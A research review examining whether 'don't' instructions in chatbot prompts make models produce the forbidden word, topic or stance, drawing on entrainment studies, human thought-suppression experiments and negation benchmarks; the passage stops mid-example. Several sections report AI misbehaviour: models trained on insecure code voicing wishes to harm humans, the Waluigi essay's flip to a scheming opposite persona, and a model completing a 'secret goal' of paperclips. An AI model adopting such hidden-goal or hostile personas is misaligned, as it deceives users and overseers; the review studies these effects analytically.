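# Prohibitions in Prompts That Call Up What They Forbid

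## What a prohibition in a prompt is, and what counts as backfiring

A prohibition in a prompt is an instruction that names something and tells a language model not to say it, do it or be it. Examples are "don't mention the price", "never use the word 'delve'" and "don't be woke". Companies write prohibitions into their chatbots' standing instructions, and users type them into the chat window when an answer annoys them. Many of these people suspect that a prohibition can bring about what it forbids, because it has to include the unwanted word to ban it. The usual alternative is positive phrasing, which states the wanted behaviour without naming the unwanted one, as in "describe only the features" instead of "don't mention the price".

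### How an instruction reaches the model

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. It handles text as tokens, which *Context Collapse* (2026) defines as discrete units, typically a word, a piece of a word or a single character. From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again. The probability of a whole sequence is therefore a product of next-token probabilities:

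p(x₁, …, x_L) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_L | x₁, …, x_L₋₁)

A model predicts each token from the prompt and the answer so far, so a forbidden word in the prompt influences the prediction of every token in the answer. Models learn to do this by practising next-word prediction, in a stage that *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls pre-training.

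The model receives a chat as a single sequence of tokens. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the code that builds it. A template takes messages from three roles (system, user and assistant), wraps each in special marker tokens and joins them together. The system message holds the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, which come before anything the user types. The markers let the model tell the roles apart, as the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) explains for one family of open models, but a prohibition in the system prompt is still part of the same sequence as the question and the answer.

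Attention carries information from earlier tokens to the position where the model predicts the next one. Each layer has many attention heads, which *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) describes as components that determine what information to focus on at each step. A head may give a lot of weight to a word hundreds of tokens back and almost none to the word beside it. Because "do not" and the word after it are different tokens, a head can weight them differently.

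A model that has only been pre-trained continues documents, so it might plausibly follow a rule with another rule. Instruction tuning trains the model further on requests paired with good replies, until doing what the text asks becomes the likely continuation. The basic objective is still to predict the next token, as Sebastian Raschka's *Next Token Prediction* points out, although developers may score only the model's predictions of the reply. Obeying "do not" is therefore a learned tendency whose strength can vary with context.

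A prohibition in a prompt changes how likely a model is to use the forbidden words, but doesn't guarantee that they become less likely. A filter that blocks the words during generation makes them impossible to produce. *Don't Say It!* (2026) tests the two separately by having models play Taboo, a party game in which a player describes a word without using a list of forbidden ones. The researchers put the list in the prompt in one condition, blocked the forbidden tokens during generation in another, and altered the model's internal representations in a third.

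### Word, topic and stance

People who say that a prohibition "plants the idea" can mean that naming a word makes the model more likely to use it, that naming a topic draws the answer towards that topic, or that naming a stance leads the model to adopt a whole character, with opinions the prompt never mentioned. Each of these could be true without the others, and the evidence for them differs considerably.

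Naming a word makes it more likely to appear, at least when nobody forbids it. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) gave five models a factual question with and without some text in front of it, sometimes just one random word, such as "Promotion" before a question about the colour of a mango's flesh. The word's probability as the answer rose in every comparison, whether the text was related, irrelevant or random. They call this contextual entrainment. The more general term is priming, a rise in the likelihood of a word or idea because it, or something related, appeared earlier in the text. The probability often rose 10- to 100-fold, but these words typically started between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000, so even a hundredfold rise can leave a word at one in 1,000.

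A likely reason is that ordinary prose repeats words. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) reports that in English Wikipedia, the more often a word has already occurred in a passage, the more likely it is to occur again. A model that predicts such text well has to learn this pattern.

Instruction tuning weakens the effect. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, found it for whole sentences across 26 models, and compared three model families before and after tuning. Putting a sentence in front of a factual question lowered accuracy by an average of between 13.5 and 31.9 percentage points in the untuned models, and between 4.5 and 15.3 in the tuned ones. Model size has a less consistent effect. Larger models in their tests were somewhat less likely to repeat the sentence, but Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better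 and Worse with Scale*, found that the largest of their older models resisted false claims four times better than the smallest and were twice as prone to copying arbitrary tokens. All three of these entrainment studies used open models and did not test the big commercial chatbots.

The pull towards a topic behaves differently from the pull to copy. Given "He likes yellow. He works as a", GPT-4o answered "school bus driver". Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, collected 109 such prompts and matched each with a control that lacked the stray detail. They then checked which of the two answers was closer in meaning to the detail. If the detail did not leak into the answer, the answer to the prompt containing it would be closer half the time. On one of their similarity measures, it was closer between 67 and 78 percent of the time across 13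 models. They picked concepts with strong associations, so these rates are a poor guide to everyday prompts. Instruction-tuned Llama models generally leaked more than untuned ones, whereas tuning reduces copying. Liu and Chu found a similar split by model size. As models grew, a sentence in the prompt boosted its own repetition less and other sentences on related subjects more.

A model can avoid a banned word and still write about things closely tied to it. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) imagine a model that is told to describe a kitchen without mentioning knives. It never writes "knife", but its description is full of cutting boards and chopping.

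The name of a stance brings more associations with it than an ordinary noun does. "Woke" belongs to a political quarrel, and anyone who reads "don't be woke" can guess who wrote it, whom the writer is annoyed with and what else the writer would like to hear. A word's frame is the set of ideas, roles and quarrels associated with it. The implied persona is the kind of speaker the instruction suggests, including traits it doesn't mention. The worry is that a model picks up the whole persona from one line, such as the one about "politically incorrect" claims in the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok.

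The best-developed account of how this could happen is Anthropic's *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026). It argues that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Its leading evidence is that when researchers trained a model to write insecure code, the model also said it wanted to harm humans. When the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, the broader harmful behavior went away. Marks, Lindsey and Olah reason that someone who sabotages code unasked is probably malicious in other ways too, while someone who writes insecure code on request is only following instructions.

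This is good evidence that traits are linked. It is weaker evidence about prompts, because training changes the model's parameters and a line in a system prompt does not. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) notes that system prompts can guide which persona a model expresses, but it is referring to prompts that describe a persona and ask for it, not prompts that describe a persona and reject it. Testing the claim about personas also requires a different measurement. Counting forbidden words is enough to test the claim about words, and a similarity score is enough for topics, but an implied persona would show up in answers about things the prompt never mentioned.

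### Failing is not the same as backfiring

Non-compliance means that the model produces the forbidden thing despite the prohibition. Backfire means that the prohibition makes the forbidden thing more likely than if the prompt hadn't mentioned it. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) uses P0, or "semantic pressure", for the probability that the model gives a certain word without a prohibition, and P1 for the same probability with one. P1 is therefore the rate of non-compliance, and backfire occurs when P1 is greater than P0.

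Two invented cases show that you can't tell whether a prohibition backfired just from how often the model violates it. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France outputs "Paris" with probability 0.90, but with probability 0.40 after "don't say Paris". In a thousand answers, the forbidden word appears 400 times instead of 900. An operator who sees those 400 will call the instruction useless, although it prevented 500 others. Now suppose a model that writes hotel descriptions mentions bedbugs with probability 0.02, and with probability 0.06 once the prompt says not to. The operator is content because 940 of a thousand descriptions comply, but the instruction has tripled the mentions.

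Averages can hide backfiring. Across the two invented cases, the mean falls from 0.46 to 0.23, so a benchmark that reported only the mean would make prohibitions appear to halve the problem. Small samples can hide it too. With 16 answers per condition, there is a 72 percent chance of seeing no bedbugs without the prohibition and a 37 percent chance with it, so someone who ran the test once could easily see none in either condition.

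Both patterns appear in real measurements. Rana ran 2,500 one-word prompts through Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The forbidden word appeared in 5 percent of answers where P0 was below 0.2 and in 44 percent where it was 0.8 or more. When the model's top answer broke the ban, the instruction had raised the word's probability in 27 percent of cases and had lowered it too little, or not moved it, in the other 73 percent. By the stricter definition, most of those failures are plain non-compliance, although Rana's subtitle is "Why Negative Constraints Backfire".

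### What to compare a prohibition with

A study can learn different things depending on the prompt it sets beside the prohibition. The bedbug example again, with invented wording:

| Comparison | Prompt set against "Describe this hotel. Don't mention bedbugs." | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | "Describe this hotel." | Does the prohibition help or backfire? |
| Mention-only control | "The last hotel had bedbugs. Describe this one." | Does the harm come from naming the word or from forbidding it? |
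| Positive phrasing | "Describe this hotel's rooms, food and location." | Which instruction works better? |
| Unrelated prohibition | "Describe this hotel. Don't mention flowers." | Would any prohibition have the same effect? |

Silence is the comparison that defines backfire, and Rana uses it. It can't explain a backfire, because a prohibition does two things at once: it names the word and it forbids it. A mention-only control, in which the word appears but nobody forbids it, pulls these apart. Call the word's probability in that control PM. Then

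P1 − P0 = (PM − P0) + (P1 − PM)

where the first bracket is the effect of naming and the second the effect of forbidding. In the bedbug case the total is +0.04. If PM is 0.08, naming added 0.06 and forbidding took 0.02 back, so "don't" was doing its job and the word's presence did the harm. If PM is 0.03, naming added only 0.01 and forbidding added 0.03. Only this last pattern would deserve the name ironic rebound in its strict sense, the return of a thought or word because of the attempt to suppress it. The experiments by Niu and colleagues and by Gonen and colleagues measure effects of naming, and contain no prohibitions at all.

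Mann and colleagues test prohibitions and report rebound. Their neutral condition leaves out the whole instruction, so comparing against it can't separate the effect of naming the word from the effect of forbidding it. They also score rebound relative to the word's probability after the longest stretches of filler text, when the prohibition is still in the prompt. The score therefore measures how the word's probability changes with distance from the instruction, and it could be high even if the prohibition made the word less likely at every distance.

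Writing a fair mention-only control is hard. Ramnauth and Scassellati ran an unusually full set of conditions on Llama-3.1-8B, including an unrelated prohibition, but their "mention" prompt is a request to include the concept. The concept appeared in 48.3 percent of answers to that prompt, compared with 10.0 percent when the prompt had no mention of it and 12.3 percent under the unrelated prohibition. They report zero for the prohibition itself, but they excluded answers that broke it before analysing that condition, leaving 375 of 408. If all 33 missing answers named the concept, the real rate was about 8 percent, not much below the rate with no mention.

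The comparison between a prohibition and a positive instruction matters most to people writing prompts, but it is also the easiest to read too much into. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) studies models that write out reasoning towards an answer they already have. It compares telling the model not to reveal the answer with giving it a structural plan to follow, and argues that the ban keeps the answer active while the plan directs the model elsewhere. That may be right, but a plan also gives the model something to work with, so it could produce better results even if the ban did no harm. A prohibition can work better than no instruction and still work less well than a good positive instruction.

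The cleanest designs change one thing at a time. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare prompts that ask the same question but differ in one attribute of the persona, because a single answer can't show how much that attribute mattered. In all six model pairs they tested, patterns fitted under one wording predicted less well after a rewording than patterns fitted to the new wording. They studied personas, but a study of prohibitions that tests only one phrasing of "don't" also risks finding patterns that hold less well for other phrasings.

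Most anecdotes make none of these comparisons. Somebody tells a chatbot to avoid a word, gets the word, and posts a screenshot. Researchers have tested the complaint in proper experiments, including one named after the pink elephant, but a screenshot is a single draw from P1 and gives no estimate of P0. Posted screenshots are also a biased sample, because people rarely post the answers in which the model complied. And visible failures more often involve words that the model was already likely to produce. If people used the two invented prompts equally often, 400 of every 460 failures would come from "Paris", even though the prohibition made that word less likely.

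## Theories of why forbidding something might call it up

Researchers who work on language models took the white bear example and the word "rebound" from psychologists' much earlier studies of unwanted thoughts in people. The results of those human experiments are more modest than their reputation suggests. For language models, there are at least four explanations of how a ban could call up the thing it bans, and each leads to a prediction that the others don't.

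### The white bear experiments

Harvard University's web page *Thought Suppression* traces the white bear experiment to Dostoyevsky, who asked in 1863 how anyone could stop thinking about a white bear. Wegner, Schneider and colleagues (1987) tested this on 34 students in *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression*. Each student sat alone with a tape recorder and said whatever came to mind during two five-minute periods. Half tried not to think of a white bear in the first period and tried to think of one in the second, and the other half did the reverse. Everyone rang a bell whenever the bear came to mind, and the researchers counted both the rings and the spoken mentions.

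Students who were trying not to think of the bear still thought of it an average of 6.8 times in five minutes, compared with 19.2 times for students who were trying to think of it. Suppression reduced the thoughts to about a third but didn't eliminate them. The paradox in the title is the rebound in the second half of the session. Once they were free to think of the bear, students who had started by suppressing the thought had it 22.1 times, compared with 16.4 times for students who had started by thinking about the bear.

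The experiment had no condition in which nobody mentioned white bears. It is safe to assume that students in that condition would hardly have thought of one, so naming and forbidding the bear together must have raised the count from about zero to 6.8. We cannot tell how much of that increase came from the forbidding. The rebound comparison is better here because both groups had heard about the bear. But the rebound appeared only after the ban had ended and the experimenter had asked for thoughts about bears, whereas a prohibition in a system prompt normally stays in force for the whole conversation. A closer parallel would be a user who forbids a topic and later asks about it.

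Wegner and colleagues attributed the rebound to how the students distracted themselves. Being told not to think of a white bear doesn't give a student anything else to think about, so the student turns to something like the light switch, loses interest, and tries something else. Each distraction becomes weakly linked to the bear and later brings it back to mind. To test this explanation, the researchers ran a second experiment in which they told one group to think of a red Volkswagen whenever the bear came to mind. In the later period, this group thought of the bear 21 times, compared with 34 for students who suppressed the thought without a replacement and 15 for students who had started by thinking about the bear.

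Telling the students to think of a Volkswagen made no reliable difference while they were suppressing thoughts of a white bear. People who write prompts sometimes cite the white bear experiment as a reason to use positive phrasing, but the positive instruction only reduced the rebound after the ban was over. The students also received that instruction together with the ban, so the experiment didn't compare a positive instruction alone with a ban alone.

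### What happens under mental load

Wegner's later theory, ironic process theory, covers the period when a person is still trying to suppress a thought. It proposes two mental processes. One searches for other things to think about, which takes effort. The other, the monitor, checks for the forbidden thought automatically and with almost no effort. A dieter with nothing else to do can think about holiday plans, and the monitor finds few thoughts of food. If the same dieter has to memorise a long number, the search weakens while the monitor continues, so thoughts of food get through. *Backfired?* (2022), a review of the field, compares four theories and calls this one the most widely accepted.

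Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020), in *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression*, tested the theory by pooling 31 studies. They compared people suppressing a thought with people concentrating on it, and expressed the difference in standard deviations. A positive number means the suppressors had more of the thought.

| When the researchers measured the thought | Average gap | 95% confidence interval |
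|---|---|---|
| During suppression, no mental load | −1.38 | −1.84 to −0.93 |
| During suppression, under load | +0.34 | +0.07 to +0.61 |
| Afterwards (rebound) | +0.19 | +0.02 to +0.35 |

By this measure, suppression works well without load but goes wrong under it, although few studies imposed a load and most of those didn't vary it within the experiment. The rebound is small, and it was no longer distinguishable from zero when Wang and colleagues corrected for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. They warn, however, that the correction is unreliable when studies differ this much. In an earlier meta-analysis, Abramowitz, Tolin and Street (2001) found a small to moderate rebound, which varied with the thought and with how researchers measured it.

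Even the result under load doesn't show the kind of backfire that matters for prompts, where forbidding something works worse than not mentioning it. Wang and colleagues deliberately left out control groups who could think about anything they liked, which would have been the human equivalent of a prompt that doesn't mention the subject. Load also disrupts concentration, so part of the 0.34 gap comes from people who tried to think about something and failed. The studies that found the effect mostly used indirect measures, such as reaction times, and the one study that asked people to report their thoughts under load didn't find it. A word can come readily to mind without the person saying it, and a prohibition in a prompt is usually about what gets said.

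### Negating a word and negating a frame

The linguist George Lakoff made a similar observation about politics in his 2004 book *Don't Think of an Elephant!*, arguing that negating a frame evokes it. When Richard Nixon told the country that he was not a crook, people thought of him as a crook. Lakoff advised politicians to describe issues in their own language and to avoid repeating their opponents' language, even to reject it. His argument implies that putting "don't be woke" in a prompt still evokes the political dispute around the word "woke".

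A listener almost certainly has to understand "crook" to understand "not a crook", but whether the idea then lingers depends on the word. In a 2004 paper, *"I Am Not Guilty" vs "I Am Innocent"*, Ruth Mayo, Yaacov Schul and Eugene Burnstein gave people negated descriptions of someone and timed how quickly they judged whether further statements fitted. When the trait had a ready opposite, as tidy has messy, people were quicker with statements that fitted the negation. When it had none, they were quicker with statements that fitted the trait the description had denied. People seem to store the opposite if there is a ready one, and otherwise to store the original idea with a "not" attached, which can later be lost.

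By this reasoning, "don't be rude" is a fairly safe instruction for a human reader, who can remember it as "be polite". "Don't be woke" is harder to rephrase this way because people disagree about its opposite, and the nearest candidate, "anti-woke", is a stance with unwanted associations of its own.

Polish experiments on negated commands come closer to the design a study of prompts would need. Maciuszek (2013), in *Don't pay attention to what you see!*, had 80 students read part of a Lucky Luke comic and then surprised them with ten questions, five about a gangster in the story. Four groups of 20 each read a different introduction, which either left the gangster out, mentioned him in passing, asked readers to pay him special attention, or told them not to pay attention to him. Most studies of this kind lack a mention-only group.

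The group with the negative command remembered the gangster better than either control group, and about as well as the group told to watch him. Mentioning him in passing gave only a small improvement, just short of statistical significance, so "don't" added something beyond naming him. However, the groups were small, and the introduction oddly said that there were many characters, "so don't pay attention to the gangster". A student could sensibly conclude from this that the gangster mattered to the experimenter. Maciuszek accepts that such deliberate reasoning may explain the memory results alongside an automatic process.

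Later experiments in the series asked students to name the colours of first names shown on a screen. Students were slower when told to pay attention to names of one nationality, but not when told to ignore them. Students told to ignore those names still remembered more of them afterwards.

All of this concerns attention and memory. Maciuszek also cites a 2006 study of speech by Lane, Groisman and Ferreira, in which telling people not to reveal a piece of information regularly made them leak it more often. That instruction is probably the nearest human equivalent of a system prompt that tells a chatbot to keep something confidential.

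### Copying the word

The simplest account of backfire in a language model is contextual entrainment, which involves no psychology. Naming the forbidden word in the prompt makes the model more likely to produce it, and the "don't" may not fully cancel that effect.

Some parts of a model work against copying. *Copy Suppression* (2023), by Callum McDougall and colleagues, analyses a single attention head in GPT-2 Small, an early and very small OpenAI model. If earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, this head attends to the earlier appearance and lowers the word's probability. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it lowers the probability of a second "love", which makes "war" more likely. Mann and colleagues describe the head as reducing the probability of words that count as forbidden, for instance because of a negated instruction. That goes beyond the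 original finding, because the head responds to repetition and would also suppress a repeated word that nobody had banned.

Because of such heads, mentioning a word can in principle make a model either more or less likely to produce it. Copying raises the word's probability, and copy suppression lowers it again if the model was already about to repeat the word. The net effect could differ between a word that was likely from the start and one that was not, and between GPT-2 Small and a current model many times its size.

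If copying causes backfire, the effect should depend on whether the exact word appears in the prompt. A mention-only control should raise the word's frequency at least as much as the prohibition does. In the notation of the previous section, PM − P0 should be positive and P1 − PM should be zero or negative. "Don't bring up insects in the beds" should also produce fewer appearances of "bedbugs" than "don't mention bedbugs", even though both forbid the same thing. Operators sometimes repeat a ban, and each repetition should increase copying, although it may also strengthen the instruction.

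### Misreading "not"

A model might also fail to connect "not" with the words it applies to. If it loses the negation, "don't mention bedbugs" works as a request to mention them. Mayo, Schul and Burnstein described a similar failure in people, who can remember an idea but lose the "not" stored with it. In a model, the failure would happen while it processes the prompt, rather than afterwards in memory.

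If models misread a ban as a request, the effect should be much larger than if they only copy the forbidden word. Misreading should push the word towards the level that a request produces, well above the level after a passing mention. Ramnauth and Scassellati's figures for one small model, 48 percent for a request and at most 8 percent for a prohibition, give a rough upper limit on misreading. If misread bans have the same effect as requests, the model misread at most about one ban in six. The rate could be higher for harder sentences, and benchmarks of negation measure how often models make such errors more generally.

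The prompt "Don't forget to mention breakfast" can distinguish misreading from copying because it contains a negation but asks for the thing it names. A model that loses the "don't" should leave breakfast out, while one that merely copies words should mention it more. Operators could also replace "don't mention" with "leave out" or "omit", which forbid the same thing without a separate word for "not". That should reduce unwanted mentions if the model is misreading the prohibition, but make little difference if it is copying words.

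### What a rule gives away

People rarely forbid what nobody was going to do. Maciuszek quotes the psychologist Peter Wason's observation that "John wasn't late for work today" suggests that he usually is. A prohibition in a prompt similarly suggests that the forbidden behavior is otherwise likely, and a model that has learned to predict text can use that information.

*The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, a March 2023 essay that circulated widely among people interested in AI safety, argues that a language model learns from many texts that rules and violations occur together, and extends the pattern to rules it has never seen. For example, someone who reads a forum rule against discussing pink elephants will expect to find users discussing them further down the page, and a law against motorbike gangs suggests that such gangs exist.

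The size of the inference depends on who writes such rules. Suppose one hotel in 100 has bedbugs. Half of the infested hotels tell their copywriter not to mention bedbugs, and so does one in 100 of the clean hotels. Among 10,000 hotels, 50 infested hotels and 99 clean ones would give that instruction. A copywriter who receives it should therefore raise their estimate of the chance of bedbugs from 1 percent to about 34 percent.

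That is a sound conclusion about the hotel, but it gives the copywriter no reason to write about bedbugs. The forum example has the same weakness, because the people who break the rule are other users, and a model would have to be writing their posts to break it. A model without instruction tuning might do that when continuing a forum page, but a chat model writes the assistant's replies.

Models sometimes fill in what a sentence presupposes. Marks and colleagues started a reply for Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, with a line of reasoning about being careful not to reveal "my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". They think it extremely implausible that training gave the model any such goal, and point out that paperclips are a stock element of stories about AI taking over. But the unfinished phrase was in the model's own reply, and it needed a goal of some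 kind to be grammatical. An operator's "don't mention bedbugs" doesn't restrict the model's next word in this way.

If this account is right, the reason given for a ban should matter. "Don't mention bedbugs, because our style guide leaves out all pests" names the insects as clearly as the bare ban, but it explains the instruction without implying that the hotel has a problem. It should therefore prompt fewer mentions of bedbugs, whereas the copying account predicts no improvement. The effect should also be strongest when the model writes in a voice other than the obedient assistant's. If asked to invent guest reviews for the same hotel, for example, the model should mention bedbugs.

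### The character an instruction implies

In the last account, the model infers what kind of speaker it should be. One version is the Waluigi essay, named after the scheming counterpart of Luigi in Nintendo's Mario games. It claims that training a model to have a desirable property makes it easier to get the model to show the exact opposite. Its main example, however, is a prompt in which a character called Bob agrees that he hates croissants. A reader who found this on the first page of a novel might suspect that Bob secretly loves them and is hiding it from the police. The essay argues that the model also considers both possibilities, that Bob hates croissants and that he is only pretending to.

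The essay gives two reasons besides the point about rules. The first is that describing a character takes a lot of information but reversing the description takes very little, so a prompt that specifies a polite, honest assistant also supplies most of the information needed to specify a rude, dishonest one. The second is that fiction tends to pair a hero with an opponent who has the reverse traits. *thoughts on the waluigi effect*, a reply to the essay, objects that the first reason shouldn't hold for simple properties. If the training text already contains plenty of both a property and its opposite, as with politeness and rudeness, the opposite was already easy to reach, and training for the property makes it no easier.

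The essay also makes the stronger claim that long conversations eventually end with the model playing the opposite character. If Bob sincerely hated croissants, he would never praise them, so one word of praise shows that he doesn't. But nothing he says can show that he isn't pretending, because a pretender can denounce croissants too. As evidence, the essay cites conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot turned rude and never became polite again.

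Simple arithmetic weakens this argument. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance at the start that Bob is pretending, and that a pretender gives himself away in 5 percent of replies. Each reply without a slip is weak evidence that he is sincere, and after 20 such replies the chance that he is pretending falls to a little under 4 percent. No more than 10 in 100 conversations go wrong, however long they continue. The stronger claim needs another assumption, such as that sincere characters sometimes change sides or that the model loses track of earlier replies. The Bing conversations are also a poor sample, as posted screenshots usually are.

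Marks and colleagues offer a more careful version, without secret opposites, in their persona selection model. They extend their reasoning about insecure code to a model trained to deny having emotions. If someone warm and friendly insisted they had no feelings, we would suspect they were hiding them. Marks and colleagues expect a model to infer something similar about the assistant it is playing. An instruction such as "never admit that you are unsure" might likewise suggest an assistant who is often unsure and dishonest about it.

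Some evidence from inside models makes this less speculative. Marks and colleagues describe an internal feature in Claude Opus 4.5 that is active in stories about people concealing their thoughts and when the model itself withholds something it knows. The two kinds of concealment seem to share part of an internal mechanism. Anthropic's *persona vectors* reports patterns of activity that control a model's character traits, and according to Marks and colleagues, system prompts can strengthen or weaken these patterns, as training can. This suggests that prompts and training affect traits in similar ways, but it doesn't cover prompts that name a trait only to reject it, which separate trait experiments examine.

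These two versions make opposite predictions about "don't be woke". In the Waluigi version, the assistant is secretly progressive and sooner or later says progressive things, which would be backfire in the strict sense. In the persona selection version, the model more plausibly takes on the outlook of someone who would write or welcome such an instruction. It would make fewer progressive statements, as the operator wanted, but it might also start to sneer at universities or climate scientists, which the prompt never mentioned.

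An experimenter could distinguish a persona effect from copying by removing the forbidden word from the prompt while keeping its tone. If the persona explanation is right, an irritable paragraph about lecturing and virtue-signalling should have much the same effect as "don't be woke". An encyclopedia's style guide that lists "woke" among a dozen loaded words to avoid should have less effect, even though it contains the word.

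### How far the comparison with people goes

Nobody has identified a part of a transformer, the type of network behind these models, that works like Wegner's monitor. A model doesn't need one to keep a forbidden word available, because the word stays in the prompt. The model also has no obvious equivalent of the effortful search that falters when a person is tired or distracted. Mann and colleagues borrow the term "load" for the filler text in ReboundBench, their collection of test prompts. Wegner's load uses up the mental capacity a person needs for distraction, whereas filler might weaken an instruction just by separating it from the answer.

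Wegner's first explanation fits language models better than his famous one. In 1987, he and his colleagues suggested that students told not to think of a white bear returned to it whenever a distracting thought ran out, because they then had to recall their instructions, which mentioned the bear. Consistent with this, most of the intrusions came when a student had finished a sentence and fallen silent. A prompt has the same problem, since its only statement of the task includes the forbidden word. But unlike a student, who can forget the instruction for a while, a model has the text of the prompt available throughout.

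Reactance, the urge to do something because it is forbidden, looks even less promising as a shared cause. Wegner and colleagues doubted that it explained their results, because telling people to think about a bear also restricts their freedom. A model could still produce rebellious text by imitating people who react that way, but then the cause would be the character it was playing, as in the persona account.

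Experiments could test how far the resemblance to human thought suppression extends. A researcher could forbid a word, lift the ban and ask about the subject, then compare the result with a conversation that had mentioned the word equally often without forbidding it. If the model used the word more after the ban than in the comparison conversation, that would resemble Wegner's rebound, and copying alone wouldn't explain it. To imitate mental load, the researcher could give the model a second task, such as keeping track of a number, without changing the prompt's length.

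Models that write out their reasoning before they answer may come closest to having a monitor, and it would be visible in that reasoning. If such a model notes that it mustn't mention bedbugs and checks its draft for them, it repeats the forbidden word with every check. If copying causes slips, this repetition should lead to more of them in the draft, but checking also gives the model a chance to remove them before it answers. Comparing how often the forbidden word appears in the reasoning, the draft and the final answer would show which effect is larger.

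## Benchmark tests of whether models read "not" correctly

If prohibitions backfire because models miss the "not", they should miss it in other sentences too. Researchers were testing for this before chatbots were common, usually by giving a model two sentences that differ only in a negation and checking whether its answers differ as they should. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that a reader of a negated sentence must at least recognise the negation and work out which part of the sentence it covers. Most of the tests below concern only recognition.

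### Early results

In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019), Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze studied BERT, a Google model that fills in blanks. BERT misread "Birds cannot ___" and completed it with "fly", the same word it gave for "Birds can ___". In a separate test, they put a stray word in front, as in "Talk? Birds can ___", and BERT often copied the stray word as its answer.

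*Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?* (2022), by Joel Jang, Seonghyeon Ye and Minjoon Seo, tested models on negated instructions rather than facts. Earlier work had found that models told not to do a task tended to do it anyway. Jang and colleagues found that larger models were little better. Examples in the prompt helped only in some situations, while fine-tuning helped in all of them. They suspected that models had rarely seen negated instructions in training.

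On a benchmark called NeQA, larger models actually did worse, a pattern known as inverse scaling. *Beyond Positive Scaling* (2023) explains how this can happen. NeQA adds negations to questions from two older collections, so a model has to know the answer to the original question and also notice that the negation reverses it. Suppose a question has two options, the model knows the original answer with probability a, and it independently takes the negation into account with probability u. Then

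accuracy on the negated question = u · a + (1 − u) · (1 − a)

The second term covers cases where the model overlooks the negation, since it is then right only if it would have got the original question wrong. If u is 0.2, raising a from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers accuracy from 0.44 to 0.26. Knowing more improves accuracy only when u is above one half. The larger models may therefore have been better informed than the small ones but no worse at negation.

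Thinh Hung Truong and colleagues found a similar trend in *Language models are not naysayers* (2023). Among the GPT-neo models they tested on negated factual statements, the smallest, with 125 million parameters, did best, and the larger ones gave wrong completions with high confidence. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), only instruction tuning weakened the trend. Chatbots now routinely undergo instruction tuning, so these early results are a poor guide to how they handle negation.

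### Current models

A model can fail a negated question because it doesn't know the subject. In *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies*, Kim, Koo and Lim raise this problem about earlier studies. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) avoid it in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* by first asking each question without the negation and keeping only the ones the model answers correctly. They then add "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" and check whether the answer changes. If the question is "What is not the capital of Spain?", any other city is a correct answer. Their 105,048 examples cover facts, logic puzzles and, for models that can process images, questions about images.

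| Model | Correct answers that the model repeated under negation |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 54% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% |

The old failure clearly persists in commercial models as well as small open ones. The commercial models GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) and Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) both did slightly worse than a 27-billion-parameter open model.

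Some of the repeated answers may be attempts to be helpful, however. "What is not the capital of Spain?" is a strange question, and someone who types it into a chatbot has quite possibly made a mistake, so a helpful assistant might answer the question they seem to have meant. Yoon and colleagues screened their questions for grammar and ambiguity, but that screening can still leave in questions that nobody would ask.

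The models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident of it. Similarly, in Rana's one-word prompts, bans failed most often on words that the model was already likely to produce. Models also tended to give certain answers to negated questions, such as "Paris" when the question was about capitals. This tendency helped unless the usual answer was the one to avoid, in which case it did harm.

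In these failures, the models may register the "not" but give it too little weight. Yoon and colleagues found the same internal changes in failed cases as in successful ones, only weaker. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, similarly found that open models contain components that process a negation correctly even when the final answer is wrong. The misreading account, by contrast, assumes that the model misses the "not" entirely. If the model only gives the "not" too little weight, the ban should still make it use the word less, though not by enough to comply, so the ban would fail without backfiring.

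Further training can remove much of the weakness. After Yoon and colleagues further trained Gemma 3 12B on negated questions from one benchmark, the share of answers that changed rose from 47 to 85 percent on the five others. The model's general abilities barely declined.

How a prompt expresses the negation also matters. *Beyond Positive Scaling* found no clear inverse scaling when the negation was a prefix such as "un-", or when "cannot" replaced "can". It attributes this to these forms replacing a word instead of adding a separate "not". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* found very different accuracy when the same negation was written as a prefix and with "not". These results make it worth comparing "don't mention" with "omit", which none of these studies did.

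### The Negation Sensitivity Index

The study whose title sounds most relevant to prompts is Katherine Elkins and Jon Chun's *When Prohibitions Become Permissions* (2026). Elkins and Chun gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery for his daughter and knows of a store that would be easy to rob. The model read the story and then one of four proposals, shortened slightly here:

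- "They should rob the store."
- "They should not rob the store."
- "They should save their daughter even if it means they must rob the store."
- "They should not save their daughter if it means they must rob the store."

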